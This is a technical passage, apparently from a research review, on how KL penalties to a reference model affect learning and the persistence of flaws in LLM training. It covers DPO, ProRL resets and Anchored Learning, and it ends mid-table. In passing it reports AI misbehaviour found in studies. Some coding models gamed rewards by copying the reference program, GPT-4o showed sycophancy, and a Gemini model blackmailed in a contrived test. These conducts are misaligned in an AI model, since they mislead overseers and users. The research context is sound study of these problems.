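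At a β of 1, the model did worse than with no training. The formula does not allow this, because the best anchored policy is always at least as accurate as the reference. Random variation may explain part of the drop. The reward also covered the answer's format and ran from −2.5 to 9.5, rather than only marking answers right or wrong. For the same reason, and because of GRPO's rescaling, we can't compare these β values with those in the first table. Adding the evil direction at the strength that had worked best against misalignment reduced accuracy to 38%, lower than with any of these penalties.

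Much smaller penalties may also slow learning. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, to write fast programs for graphics processors. After about 40 steps, the model's reasoning began to open with phrases such as "Okay Amigos", and it later collapsed into repetitive nonsense. They added a KL penalty to keep the model stable. With β at 0.001, the reward levelled off, while the run without a penalty kept improving. They report that neither this value nor 0.01 made the model more stable. Limiting the size of each update and changing how the training objective accounts for response length worked better, delaying the nonsense until step 100.

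Even a β of 0.001 may be large enough to do this, because the penalty adds up over long responses. The model's responses ran to 16,000 tokens or more, and at that length an average drift of 0.06 nats per token comes to about 1,000 nats, for which the penalty would cancel a reward of 1. A drift of 1,000 nats would be enough to reach almost any program the model could write, so the penalty may have acted mostly on small changes of wording in the reasoning, though the experiment didn't test this.

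The evidence is also thin, because the published comparison at 0.001 is a single run. A plateau can have causes other than anchoring. In a simpler version of the training, where the model had only one attempt at each program, the reward levelled off after 50 steps even though β was zero. Baronio and colleagues attribute that plateau to the model having no chance to fix nearly correct programs.

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Baronio and colleagues set it to zero in their single-attempt run so that the model could move freely away from its reference, following the developers of DeepCoder, an earlier coding model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* lists other methods that remove the penalty to encourage exploration, including DAPO, a widely used RL recipe. Other researchers keep the penalty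 but vary its strength or the words it covers. *Ignore the KL penalty!*, by Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, belongs to this second group and concerns exploration on a few critical words.

The practice suggests that developers expect the penalty to have some drawback. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could do without an anchor for safety. The penalty was originally used in RL to guard against flawed rewards, a purpose that matters less, but still matters, when a program checks the answer. Smaller models in the graphics-processor project earned rewards by copying the reference program they were supposed to replace, and the researchers stopped this with stricter checks.

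None of this shows that an anchor must greatly limit learning in RL. As the previous section noted, Chen, Razin and colleagues saw little change on most tasks when they turned off their anchor. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general conversation. It scored conversation on a scale where 0 is the level before the second stage and 100 is the level reached without any KL penalty.

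With reverse KL, the three models scored 85, 102 and 78. With forward KL, they scored 93, 98 and 102. The largest loss was about a fifth of the improvement, and three of the six cases showed little or no loss. This setup draws the prompts for the penalty separately from the conversation prompts, which probably helped. A method that anchors only the model's correct responses did slightly better overall.

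These RL experiments show how an anchor of a given strength affects learning, but not whether it would protect alignment. Baronio and colleagues scored their programs for correctness and speed, and the Qwen3 experiment scored mathematics and conversation. The reference in each case was the model the researchers started from, and nobody had established what β would preserve its safe behaviour. The experiments therefore cannot support the claim that the need to learn conflicts with the need to protect alignment.

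### What the trade-off theorems prove

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to settle this question with theorems in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. The theorems don't show that some loss of capability is unavoidable, although the title suggests it.

They first consider a developer who fine-tunes on a new task and adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for doing badly on a set of safety examples. If the aligned reference wrote those examples, this is an anchor with forward KL, because the average loss on responses drawn from the reference equals the forward KL plus a constant. The capability gap is the difference between the model's loss on the new task and the lowest loss possible. The theorem states that

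capability gap ≤ λ × the sum, over prompts common to both datasets, of (the prompt's share of the safety data) × (the KL divergence between the safety answers and the task answers).

In the pharmacist example, suppose that questions about drug doses make up 1% of the safety data, where the example responses are usually refusals, and also occur in the task data, where the responses are usually answers. If the two sets of responses are 2 nats apart and λ is 0.5, the gap is at most 0.5 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.01 nats. A larger λ, more shared prompts or a sharper disagreement would each raise this limit.

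But the theorem only limits how large the loss can be, so the loss could still be zero. To prove that anchoring must reduce capability, the researchers would need a lower bound above zero, meaning a positive amount that the gap can never fall below. The theorem does prove that there is no loss when the two datasets have no prompts in common, however large λ is, because the sum is then zero and the gap cannot be negative.

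That guarantee depends on the model being able to give the ideal response to every prompt in both datasets at once. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one kind can interfere with another. The guarantee also concerns the overlap between the full ranges of prompts that the two datasets represent, and nobody can measure that overlap directly.

The other two theorems concern a developer who limits how far the weights may move. One shows that the safety loss rises by at most the permitted distance times the loss's sensitivity to the weights. The other shows that the remaining capability gap is at most the original gap minus the improvement from one well-chosen step, which is larger when the task data produce larger gradients. This second bound can hold only if the permitted distance is large enough for that step, since a model whose weights cannot move learns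 nothing.

In the accompanying experiments, Chen, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the Orca dataset, then fine-tuned it on other datasets with different values of λ. Higher values kept the model closer to its Orca training but left a larger gap on the new task. The gap was smallest for code, which has little in common with Orca's prompts, and larger for Alpaca, a set of general instructions much like Orca's. Limiting the weights restricted learning more than penalising errors on the safety examples did.

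Orca consists of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4, not dangerous requests and refusals, so "safety" in these results means faithfulness to GPT-4's way of answering ordinary questions. The pattern still suggests that a developer can reduce how much anchoring limits learning by choosing anchoring prompts unlike those of the new task.

### Facts, skills and how rare they are

Whether a useful update requires behaviour that is rare in the reference depends on what the developer wants to add. For many skills, the model already succeeds some of the time. The Qwen model in the mathematics experiment started at 66%. Before RL, QwQ-32B produced a correct program in 11% of its attempts when given eight turns to improve each one. By the first formula, a model whose reference succeeds 11% of the time reaches 95% even with β at 0.2.

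A skill also tends to have many correct solutions, and q is their total probability. The reference may be very likely to produce some correct proof or program even though any particular one is extremely unlikely. RL can then find solutions close to the reference, as the *RL's Razor* experiments in the previous section showed. SFT on a fixed set of solutions is more likely to conflict with the anchor, because it raises the probability of those particular solutions, including their incidental wording.

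A new fact leaves the model fewer correct answers to choose from. Suppose a company has appointed a new chief executive. Her name is the only correct answer, and the reference gives it a probability of one in a million. RL will almost never sample the name, so the developer has to supply it through SFT or put it in the prompt. If the name is treated as a single word, the SFT calculation implies that the anchored model would give it 69% of the time with β at 0.1, 26% at 0.3 and 9% at 1. The anchor therefore becomes a serious obstacle somewhere between β values of 0.1 and 1.

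None of the experiments above tests whether an anchored model can learn plain facts. Kaczér and colleagues chose Faroese because they expected it to require substantial new knowledge, but a model can find the answers in the passages. Altered arithmetic is perhaps a closer test, since the model must replace an answer to which it assigns high probability with one to which it assigns low probability. If corrected facts behave the same way, anchoring will hinder learning most where the reference model assigns high probability to an outdated answer.

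A developer can estimate roughly how much anchoring will block learning by sampling the reference many times on the new task before training. If it succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, a moderate anchor should leave room to learn. If it never succeeds, its true success rate could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Reading some of the failures can help in that case, because a correct answer in the wrong format needs a much smaller change than an answer the model has never given.

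## Whether anchoring preserves the reference model's flaws

An anchor penalises any departure from the reference model's behaviour, including its flaws. Whether a flaw survives depends largely on whether the new training discourages it. If raters mark down a wrong answer on thousands of prompts, the reward for correcting it can outweigh the penalty, but correcting a bias that nobody has noticed earns no reward and still incurs the penalty.

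### Which flaws new training opposes

The table sorts the flaws a reference can carry by what has to happen before training works against them.

| Flaw | Example | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated fact | Naming a chief executive who has left | Someone supplies the new name |
| Error | Converting a dose wrongly | A rater or a program catches the mistake |
| Needless refusal | Declining the pharmacist's question | Raters see the refusal beside a good answer and prefer the answer |
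| Flattery | Praising a weak business plan | Raters prefer criticism to praise |
| Bias | Scoring the same job application lower under a foreign name | Someone compares responses to different prompts |
| Badly specified values | Staying neutral on every contested subject because the instructions were too broad | The developer changes the instructions and collects new examples |

Bias is easy to miss because raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Each assessment of a job application can look reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only when someone changes the applicant's name and asks the model again.

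Flattery is easier to see, but some raters like it, so training on their ratings can make it worse. OpenAI partly blamed its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Whether training targets a flaw can also change from one run to the next. A developer who uses RL to improve a model's mathematics doesn't reward it for answering the pharmacist, even if many pharmacists have complained.

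### How large a majority it takes to correct a flaw

Developers often collect preference data by showing people two responses to a prompt and asking which is better. Suppose one response has the flaw, the other corrects it, and a share α of raters prefer the corrected one. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a reward and α/(1−α) equals the exponential of the difference between the two rewards (corrected minus flawed).

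In the best anchored policy, as the first section explained, a response has a probability proportional to R(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ). Dividing this expression for the corrected response by the same expression for the flawed one gives

new odds = reference odds × ( α/(1−α) )^(1/β),

where both odds are those of the corrected response against the flawed one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that this holds for anchored RL and also for DPO, a cheaper method described below.

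Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to give the flawed answer as the corrected one, and 70% of raters prefer the corrected one. The reference odds of the corrected answer are 0.05, and α/(1−α) is 2.33. With β at 1, the new odds are 0.05 × 2.33, or about 0.12, so the model is still more than 8 times as likely to give the flawed answer. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 2.33 to the tenth power, about 4,800, and the model is about 240 times as likely to give the corrected answer.

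The corrected answer becomes more likely than the flawed one when α/(1−α) is greater than the reference model's odds of giving the flawed answer over the corrected one, raised to the power β. The table shows the share of raters who must prefer the corrected answer for this to happen.

| Reference's odds for the flawed answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 51.7% | 55.2% | 66.7% |
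| 20 to 1 | 57.4% | 71.1% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 66.6% | 88.8% | 99.9% |

An anchor therefore works like a supermajority rule for correcting flaws. The required majority depends on β, which the developer chooses, and on how strongly the reference favours the flaw, which developers rarely choose. The correction of a plain factual error will usually get the required majority, because nearly all raters who recognise the error will agree, but a change that divides raters may not.

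If raters split evenly, the multiplier is 1 and the flaw stays the same at any β. If most raters prefer the flaw, training amplifies it more with a weak anchor than with a strong one. For example, if 60% of raters prefer flattery to honest criticism and the reference model favors flattery by 20 to 1, training to the optimum raises those odds to 30 to 1 when β is 1 and to about 1,150 to 1 when β is 0.1.

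For complete responses, the odds can be far more lopsided than 20 to 1. If two responses are each 200 words long, and the reference gives each word of the corrected response a probability 10% lower than the matching word of the flawed one, the odds against the corrected response are about 1.4 billion to 1. With β at 0.1, correcting that ranking requires 89% of raters to prefer the corrected response.

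The formula also applies to a model's general behaviour, which is what users see, if every corrected response earns one reward and every flawed response earns another. The odds are then the ratio of the two groups' total probabilities. A model can answer the pharmacist most of the time even if it gives one particular answer a much lower probability than one particular refusal.

### Why real training corrected so few rankings

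The formula describes training carried to its optimum. Most of the evidence on whether real training gets there comes from DPO (direct preference optimization), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains on the preference pairs directly, with no separate reward network and no sampling of new responses. Write M for ln P(corrected) − ln P(flawed) under the new model, and M_R for the same difference under the reference. The loss for a pair is

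−ln σ( β × (M − M_R) ),

where σ turns a logit into a probability, as before. Training changes M, while M_R is a constant offset for each pair, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) puts it.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested versions of Zephyr, Tülu 2, Gemma and Llama 2, four openly available models from 2023 and 2024 that developers had trained on preferences with DPO or RL. The models assigned a higher raw likelihood to the response people preferred in only 40–42% of pairs. With perfect optimisation, the median share across a range of β values would have been between 93% and 99%.

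Length explains some of the gap, because people tend to prefer longer responses but every extra word lowers a response's raw likelihood. When the researchers divided by length, the models ranked 53–54% of pairs correctly, compared with ideal medians of 73% to 98%. The ideal figures may also be too high, because the researchers set α just below 1 where raters were unanimous, which makes the multiplier very large.

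They then trained three older models with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. In the run they describe most fully, on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss fell steadily. But when the loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had originally misranked. Further training corrected more of them, but by then the model was overfitting, meaning it was getting better on its training pairs and worse on new ones.

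Their Theorem 4.1 explains how the loss can fall so far with so few corrections. Let c be ln( R(flawed)/R(corrected) ), which is positive when the reference misranks the pair. The new model ranks the pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most −ln σ(βc).

Before training, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, on every pair. With β at 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.55 or less to correct a 20-to-1 error, and to 0.11 or less to correct the 200-word example. On the 200-word example, the loss could fall to 0.20 and the model would still favour the flawed response by more than 400 to 1.

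DPO's updates can also weaken before the model corrects the reference's ranking. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". The strength of the update on a pair is proportional to σ( −β × (M − M_R) ), which starts at 0.5. In their example, β is 1 and the reference favours the flawed response by about 20 to 1. When the new model still wrongly favours that response by 2.7 to 1, this factor has already fallen to 0.12, less than a quarter of its starting value.

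None of this changes the optimum. Most preference datasets record one rater's choice or the majority's, so on the recorded data α is 1 and the formula puts no limit on the new odds. A flexible enough network, trained for long enough, would correct every pair. Developers stop much earlier to avoid overfitting, and by then the model has lowered its DPO loss by improving on the reference, whether or not it has corrected the ranking. The low accuracies are therefore stronger evidence of a problem with finite training on this loss than with the optimum of the anchored objective.

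### What later work confirmed, repaired and disputed

The problem extends beyond the models of 2024. Yuan and colleagues measured how three versions of Llama 3 8B ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Even the best version misranked about 45% of them.

Their fix, HyPO, removes the anchor only where the reference is wrong. It sets M_R to zero in the DPO loss whenever M_R is negative, so the gradient on a misranked pair no longer fades early. With otherwise identical training, the model trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the one trained with DPO.

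This is a real improvement, but the model still misranked about four pairs in ten when the anchor no longer preserved the errors. The version that misranked 45% of UltraFeedback had been trained with SimPO, which uses no reference model, so the anchor can explain only part of the failure. Length probably explains another part, since both measurements use raw likelihood and SimPO optimises likelihood per word.

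Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, had already proposed loosening the anchor gradually on pairs the reference ranks badly. On the 20% of test pairs where the reference's preference was furthest from the raters', DPO training left the model further from the raters than the reference had been, while MIPO training brought it closer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *FocalPO*. They reasoned that if DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, training should give those pairs less weight. Their method, which does this, also beat DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a stronger model judges responses to 805 prompts, its length-adjusted win rate with Llama 3 8B was 54.7%, against 48.2% for DPO. Giving misranked pairs extra weight did worse than DPO.

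The two repairs conflict less than they seem to, because they use different definitions of a misranked pair. Liu and colleagues count a pair as misranked when the new model favours the corrected response less than the reference did, while Yuan and colleagues do so when the reference gives the flawed response the higher probability. If the reference favours the flawed response 20 to 1 and the new model favours it only 3 to 1, the pair is not misranked by the first definition, but HyPO still trains the model to correct it.

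Both groups report better chat scores, but these don't show that a model has lost particular flaws. HyPO's main reported gain over DPO comes partly from a stronger reference and an extra margin in the loss. On Llama 3, changing the anchor alone accounted for 4.7 of the 8.9 points gained.

A model that ranks responses more accurately does not necessarily write better ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and response quality rose together while the model stayed near the reference. When it moved further away, accuracy kept rising but quality fell.

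*Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a case where the DPO loss improves while the answers get worse. Suppose the reference model gives only two responses, one good and one slightly less good, and the training pairs compare just those two. The DPO loss depends only on the odds between them. A new model can shift those odds toward the better response while moving most of its probability to a third, terrible response that never appears in the data.

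Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) challenge the optimum most directly, in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The odds formula assumes that a model can adjust the probability of every response independently, which real networks can't do because the same weights affect many responses. They show that DPO can therefore produce a model that reverses people's preferences, even with unlimited, accurate data.

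One example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, with all three equally likely. If nearly all the training pairs compare A with C, and raters prefer A, DPO raises θ, which also lowers the probability of B, the best response.

With β at 1, fitting the comparisons between A and C brings θ to about 1. The model then gives A 67% of the time and B only 9%, and its average reward falls from 1 to 0.85. Anchored RL with an accurate reward would not cause this drop, because at its optimum the average reward is never lower than the reference's.

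A large network has far more parameters than this one-parameter model, so the example shows what can happen, but not how often it does. Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss. They report that it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

### Flaws the new training does not touch

If raters have no preference between a flawed response and a corrected one, or if training never compares them, the rewards are equal. The best anchored policy on that prompt is then the reference itself, for any β above zero. Without the anchor, the objective favors neither response, and the flaw may stay, shrink or grow as a side effect of training on other things. The anchor suppresses these side effects, whether they would reduce the flaw or worsen it.

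A developer could measure this by training two successors from the same flawed reference on the same data, one with an anchor and one without, and comparing the flaw in both. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this comparison for one flaw. The researchers traced the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models took on 550 questions about contested subjects such as abortion, immigration and climate policy. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, neutral or opposing.

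The base models first went through SFT on datasets that included WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. On the contested subjects, 72% of the examples the researchers retrieved from WildChat were neutral. Of 500 neutral examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals or near-refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so the training data had picked up GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid answering.

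From there it passed into the new models, at least as neutrality. SFT on WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's responses on immigration by 38 percentage points. SFT on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions, raised it by only 1 point but made the model more supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

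Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets with three methods: PPO, a standard RL algorithm, with a KL penalty; DPO, whose loss compares the model with a reference; and SimPO, which uses no reference. On abortion, immigration and climate policy, training on UltraFeedback reduced the neutral share by an average of 11 points with PPO, 12 with DPO and 17 with SimPO.

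The unanchored method changed the models somewhat more, but all three methods left the positions from SFT largely in place, mainly because of the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same position and differed in style or length, so these pairs didn't train the models away from the neutrality they had inherited. This is evidence that flaws persist when training doesn't target them, but only weak evidence that anchoring is the cause. The researchers also counted neutral responses, not refusals, in the trained models, so we don't know how much of GPT-3.5's reluctance remained in them.

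To see what happens when training does target a position, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing response. They trained some models to prefer the supporting responses and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of responses taking the preferred position. The model is the small Llama after SFT on WildChat.

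| Method | Preferred position | Abortion | Climate action | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | Support | −1 | +5 | 0 |
| PPO with KL penalty | Oppose | +1 | +4 | +8 |
| DPO | Support | +84 | +44 | +53 |
| DPO | Oppose | +90 | +57 | +46 |
| SimPO, no reference | Support | +43 | +24 | +15 |
| SimPO, no reference | Oppose | 0 | +2 | +2 |

PPO preserved the model's positions almost completely, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. Their evidence is that a large penalty coefficient β kept the positions nearly fixed, while a smaller one let them move further. The comparison between methods is less informative because DPO ran with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. SimPO had no anchor, yet it barely moved the model towards opposition, a position the model rarely took before training. A flaw can apparently survive without an anchor because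 training starts from the flawed model and takes small steps.

DPO removed almost all the neutral responses on abortion. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that DPO corrects fewer than 10% of misranked pairs, because here every pair on a subject favoured the same side, and the researchers measured the general position of new responses instead of the ranking of particular ones. An inherited refusal may be easy to remove once a developer has collected examples that oppose it.

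They report that smaller values of β in DPO held the model closer to the reference, which is the opposite of what the odds formula gives. The formula describes the optimum, and after three passes through the data the model may still be far from it.

Similarly, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pre-training and SFT rather than later stages such as RL. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming it applies to other models.

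A follow-up post, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, examines three "hereditary traits" of a Gemini model that had been through SFT only: confusion about the date, expressions of negative emotion, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team found that deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. If a developer's SFT data keep reintroducing the flaw, removing the anchor from later training would not help.

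There is even less evidence on other untargeted flaws. Alpaca's examples supported the subject under discussion 67% of the time, which Bhatia and colleagues connect with the tendency of machine-written data to be too agreeable. Such data could plausibly teach a model to flatter users, but supporting climate action is different from flattering a user. The experiments also don't track whether a bias like the one in job applications passes from a reference model to its successor, so the argument that anchoring preserves such flaws depends on the mathematics.

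### Should the reference's values be the standard?

People agree that a model should stop making factual errors, but they may disagree about whether the reference's values are flawed. Neutrality on abortion, for example, could be an evasion that the model inherited from GPT-3.5, or it could be what a developer wants from a product with millions of users.

The case for anchoring to the reference's values is that the developer has tested the reference but not its successor. In Bhatia and colleagues' DPO runs, reversing the labels on the same prompts and responses was enough to move a model to either side of the abortion question. If a careless contractor or a skewed set of users can supply such labels, a developer has good reason to make large shifts difficult and to review any that occur. The supermajority rule therefore looks sensible, since a 55% majority among raters is a poor reason to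 change what a model tells everyone.

OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic update supports this view. The earlier model was safer because people had already used it for some time.

The objection is that a model can pass its developer's tests with values the developer never chose. The WildChat models became neutral because of the data their developers happened to use, and they would have passed a test for dangerous answers. An anchor protects such accidental values just as it protects those a developer considered carefully. It most strongly protects whatever the reference model does most consistently, which may have little to do with how much thought anyone gave it.

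The supermajority rule looks worse when the reference has a flaw to correct. Suppose a developer decides that its model should discuss assisted dying with adults who ask, but the reference favors declining by 1,000 to 1. With β at 0.3, training will not reverse this unless at least 89% of raters prefer a discussion, and on such a subject they probably won't. The developer may have consulted doctors, patients and lawyers before deciding, but the formula uses the raters' choices and the reference's probabilities, not that advice.

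A developer can avoid this problem by writing new guidelines and asking raters to apply them instead of their own opinions. If the guidelines are clear, α rises towards 1 and training overcomes even a fairly strong anchor. The decision is then recorded in a document that people can read and dispute.

OpenAI's specification has a rule against sycophancy, so the company could call the update's flattery a fault without assuming that the previous version was right.

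A developer can therefore require review of changes in values without penalizing them. It can ask the reference and its successor the same contested questions and have people examine every large difference in the answers before release. Reviewers use the reference to identify what has changed and the specification to decide whether the change is acceptable. This works only for questions someone thought to include, so a penalty may still be useful for shifts nobody anticipated. But where the developer has deliberately changed the specification, a penalty for leaving the old behaviour works against that change.

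## Replacing or moving the reference during training

A fixed reference can block new skills and preserve old flaws. One remedy is a reference reset, in which the developer replaces the reference with a frozen copy of the current model. This returns the KL penalty to zero, so the model can move further from the original reference.

### How resets loosen the limit

In the pharmacist example, training with β at 1 raises the share of questions answered from 10% to 23%. If that model becomes the new reference, a second round raises the share to 45%. After five such rounds the model answers 94% of the time, the same as after one round with the original reference and β at 0.2. In general, n rounds at the same β, with the reference replaced after each round, have the same optimum as a single round at β/n.

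Resets therefore also reduce the supermajority of raters needed to correct a flaw. If the reference favours a flawed answer by 20 to 1 and β is 1, 95% of raters must prefer the better answer to correct the flaw in a single round, but only 57% must prefer it over ten rounds.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason not to simply lower β. In its constructed example, the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet ordinary RL makes that response exponentially rarer before the model learns to prefer it. The average reward rises meanwhile, because the model is shifting towards responses that are good but not the best. Learning then almost stops, because the best response has become too rare to influence the updates.

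A KL penalty towards a fixed reference doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak to allow near-maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls the model back only after most of the damage is done. A strong penalty with repeated resets of the reference avoids the problem, because each round is small and easy to solve, and the rounds together still reach the highest reward. The proof covers a simplified model that learns on top of fixed features. It also concerns only the reward, so it is reassuring only if the reward is right.

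Resets may help somewhat with faulty rewards too. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that models often exploit a reward at sharp peaks, where a small change in the model changes its score a lot. In their experiments, resets led models to flatter regions where the reward was more accurate, and improved results on a summarisation task. They don't show that resets keep a model out of flat regions where the reward is wrong, as it could be for flattery that most raters enjoy.

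### ProRL step by step

The best-known use of resets is NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trains a small reasoning model for much longer than usual. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses, a program scored them, and GRPO made the better ones more likely.

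In long runs of this kind, the responses tend to become too similar, which leaves the algorithm little to compare. The researchers kept a KL penalty partly to slow this down. But as the model moved away from its reference, the penalty made up a larger share of the objective and the updates shrank. They then replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and cleared the optimizer's running record of past gradients, which it uses to set the size of each update.

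Training took eight runs. The first covered mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Scores rose at first, then became unstable. When the researchers extended that run, the score on a set of Codeforces competitive programming problems fell sharply. They reset the reference and the optimizer and resumed with the same settings, and validation scores kept improving.

The later runs also changed things other than the reference. The researchers added instruction-following data in the third run and penalised responses that failed to end properly in the fourth and fifth. They doubled the number of responses per problem in the sixth and seventh, with two more resets, and doubled the maximum response length in the eighth.

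Liu, Diao and colleagues report average improvements over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model scored badly even on simple algebra because it put its answers in the wrong markup.

The recovery after the first run is the best evidence for resets, since the other settings stayed the same. But the researchers did not test a new reference without a fresh optimizer, so we can't tell which one helped. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) removed resets and the KL penalty together, and performance dropped substantially, so the effect of resets alone is again unclear.

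The second version, described in NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, replaces the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or when KL spikes or validation scores stall. At that rate, 3,000 steps include 6 to 15 resets. This version keeps the optimizer's state, so clearing it is apparently not essential. NVIDIA reports that the model after 3,000 steps did better overall than the earlier one after 2,000, despite training with half the context length. The two versions also differ in other ways, including the algorithm and a penalty on long responses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the resets either.

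ProRL's first version set β at 0.0001, a tenth of the value at which Baronio and colleagues saw learning level off. The ProRL researchers chose it to keep training stable, and a penalty that small may do little to preserve the model's refusals.

### Two designs with a moving target

A developer can move the training target continually instead of replacing the reference at intervals. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called Anchored Learning. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on the new task in the ordinary way and freeze the result. They then train the original model towards a target halfway between its current policy and the frozen one. After several passes through the data they compute a new halfway target, and they repeat this for five rounds.

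The frozen model here is the fine-tuned copy that training moves toward, unlike an aligned reference, which is the model training started from. Suppose the original model gives the new answer 1% of the time and the fine-tuned copy gives it 99% of the time. If each round's target is the average of the current model's probabilities and the fine-tuned copy's, and training matches every target exactly, the model gives the new answer 50% of the time after one round, 74.5% after two and about 96% after five.

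The main experiments average the logits instead, which favours stability slightly more. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two tasks, synthetic school mathematics and medical calculations. The general score is the average of six tests of knowledge, coding and arithmetic.

| Method | Mathematics | General score afterwards | Medical calculations | General score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
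| No further training | 18.4% | 57.1% | 13.3% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary SFT | 100.0% | 1.7% | 57.4% | 2.6% |
| SFT with a fixed KL penalty | 60.6% | 11.9% | 35.6% | 9.2% |
| SFT with a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0% | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.8% |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6% | 53.3% | 56.3% | 51.1% |

Anchored Learning did far better than the fixed KL penalty, though the researchers report only one strength for that penalty. Lowering the learning rate alone gave most of the same benefit. The moving target added about three or four more points of general ability and took one and a half to two times as much compute as ordinary SFT.

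The result is odd because, in theory, the method converges to the fine-tuned copy, which had lost nearly all its general ability. The likely explanation is that the theory covers only responses to the new task's prompts. Two models can give nearly the same answers to mathematics questions but behave very differently elsewhere, depending on how training changed their weights.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model frozen and uses it to edit the current model's responses. The original model receives the question and the response, with instructions to copy the response if it is correct and otherwise change it as little as possible. An SFT term trains the current model towards the edited version only if that version earns a higher reward.

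Ma and colleagues trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on programming problems and tested it on four other sets. Its average score rose from 25.2% to 33.0%, compared with 29.3% for DAPO. Training took 26.3 hours instead of 17.8. They report a 30.8% advantage over DAPO, but that is the relative gain over the untrained model. The advantage over DAPO is about 13%.

In separate runs on dialogue and code, a fixed KL penalty made the reward level off early, training with no constraint collapsed, and training with the refiner kept improving. The researchers had raised the learning rate until training with the fixed penalty began to collapse, then adjusted the penalty to stabilise it. The comparison was therefore made under difficult conditions, and a fixed penalty may do better under ordinary ones.

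An editor can correct mistakes that it makes when answering directly. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, both the current model and the original chose the tortoise. When editing that answer, the original changed it to the hare. An ordinary KL penalty would have favoured the original's mistake.

The reward filter makes the method much less useful for protecting alignment. Suppose the current model flatters a user, the original model edits the flattery out, and a faulty reward scores the honest version lower. The filter then discards the correction. The refiner can repair broken code or an unfinished sentence, but it can't correct bad behaviour that the reward favours.

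### How small steps add up

The drawback of moving the reference is that limiting the change at each step does not limit the total change. We can see how quickly a guarantee disappears by measuring change in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses. Total variation ranges from 0 to 1 and, by Pinsker's inequality, is at most √(KL/2).

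Suppose the model can move 0.05 nats between resets. The total variation between one reset and the next is then at most √0.025, or 0.158. These bounds add, giving 0.95 after six resets and 1.11 after seven. Total variation can never exceed 1, so after seven resets the bound no longer rules out a complete change in the model.

The model might also have changed very little, since steps can cancel out. But a reward that keeps pushing in one direction can use most of the allowance. Suppose the original model complies with a dangerous request one time in a thousand, and each step lets the new model move by 0.05 nats of reverse KL on that request. The table shows the highest possible compliance rate after each step.

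| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
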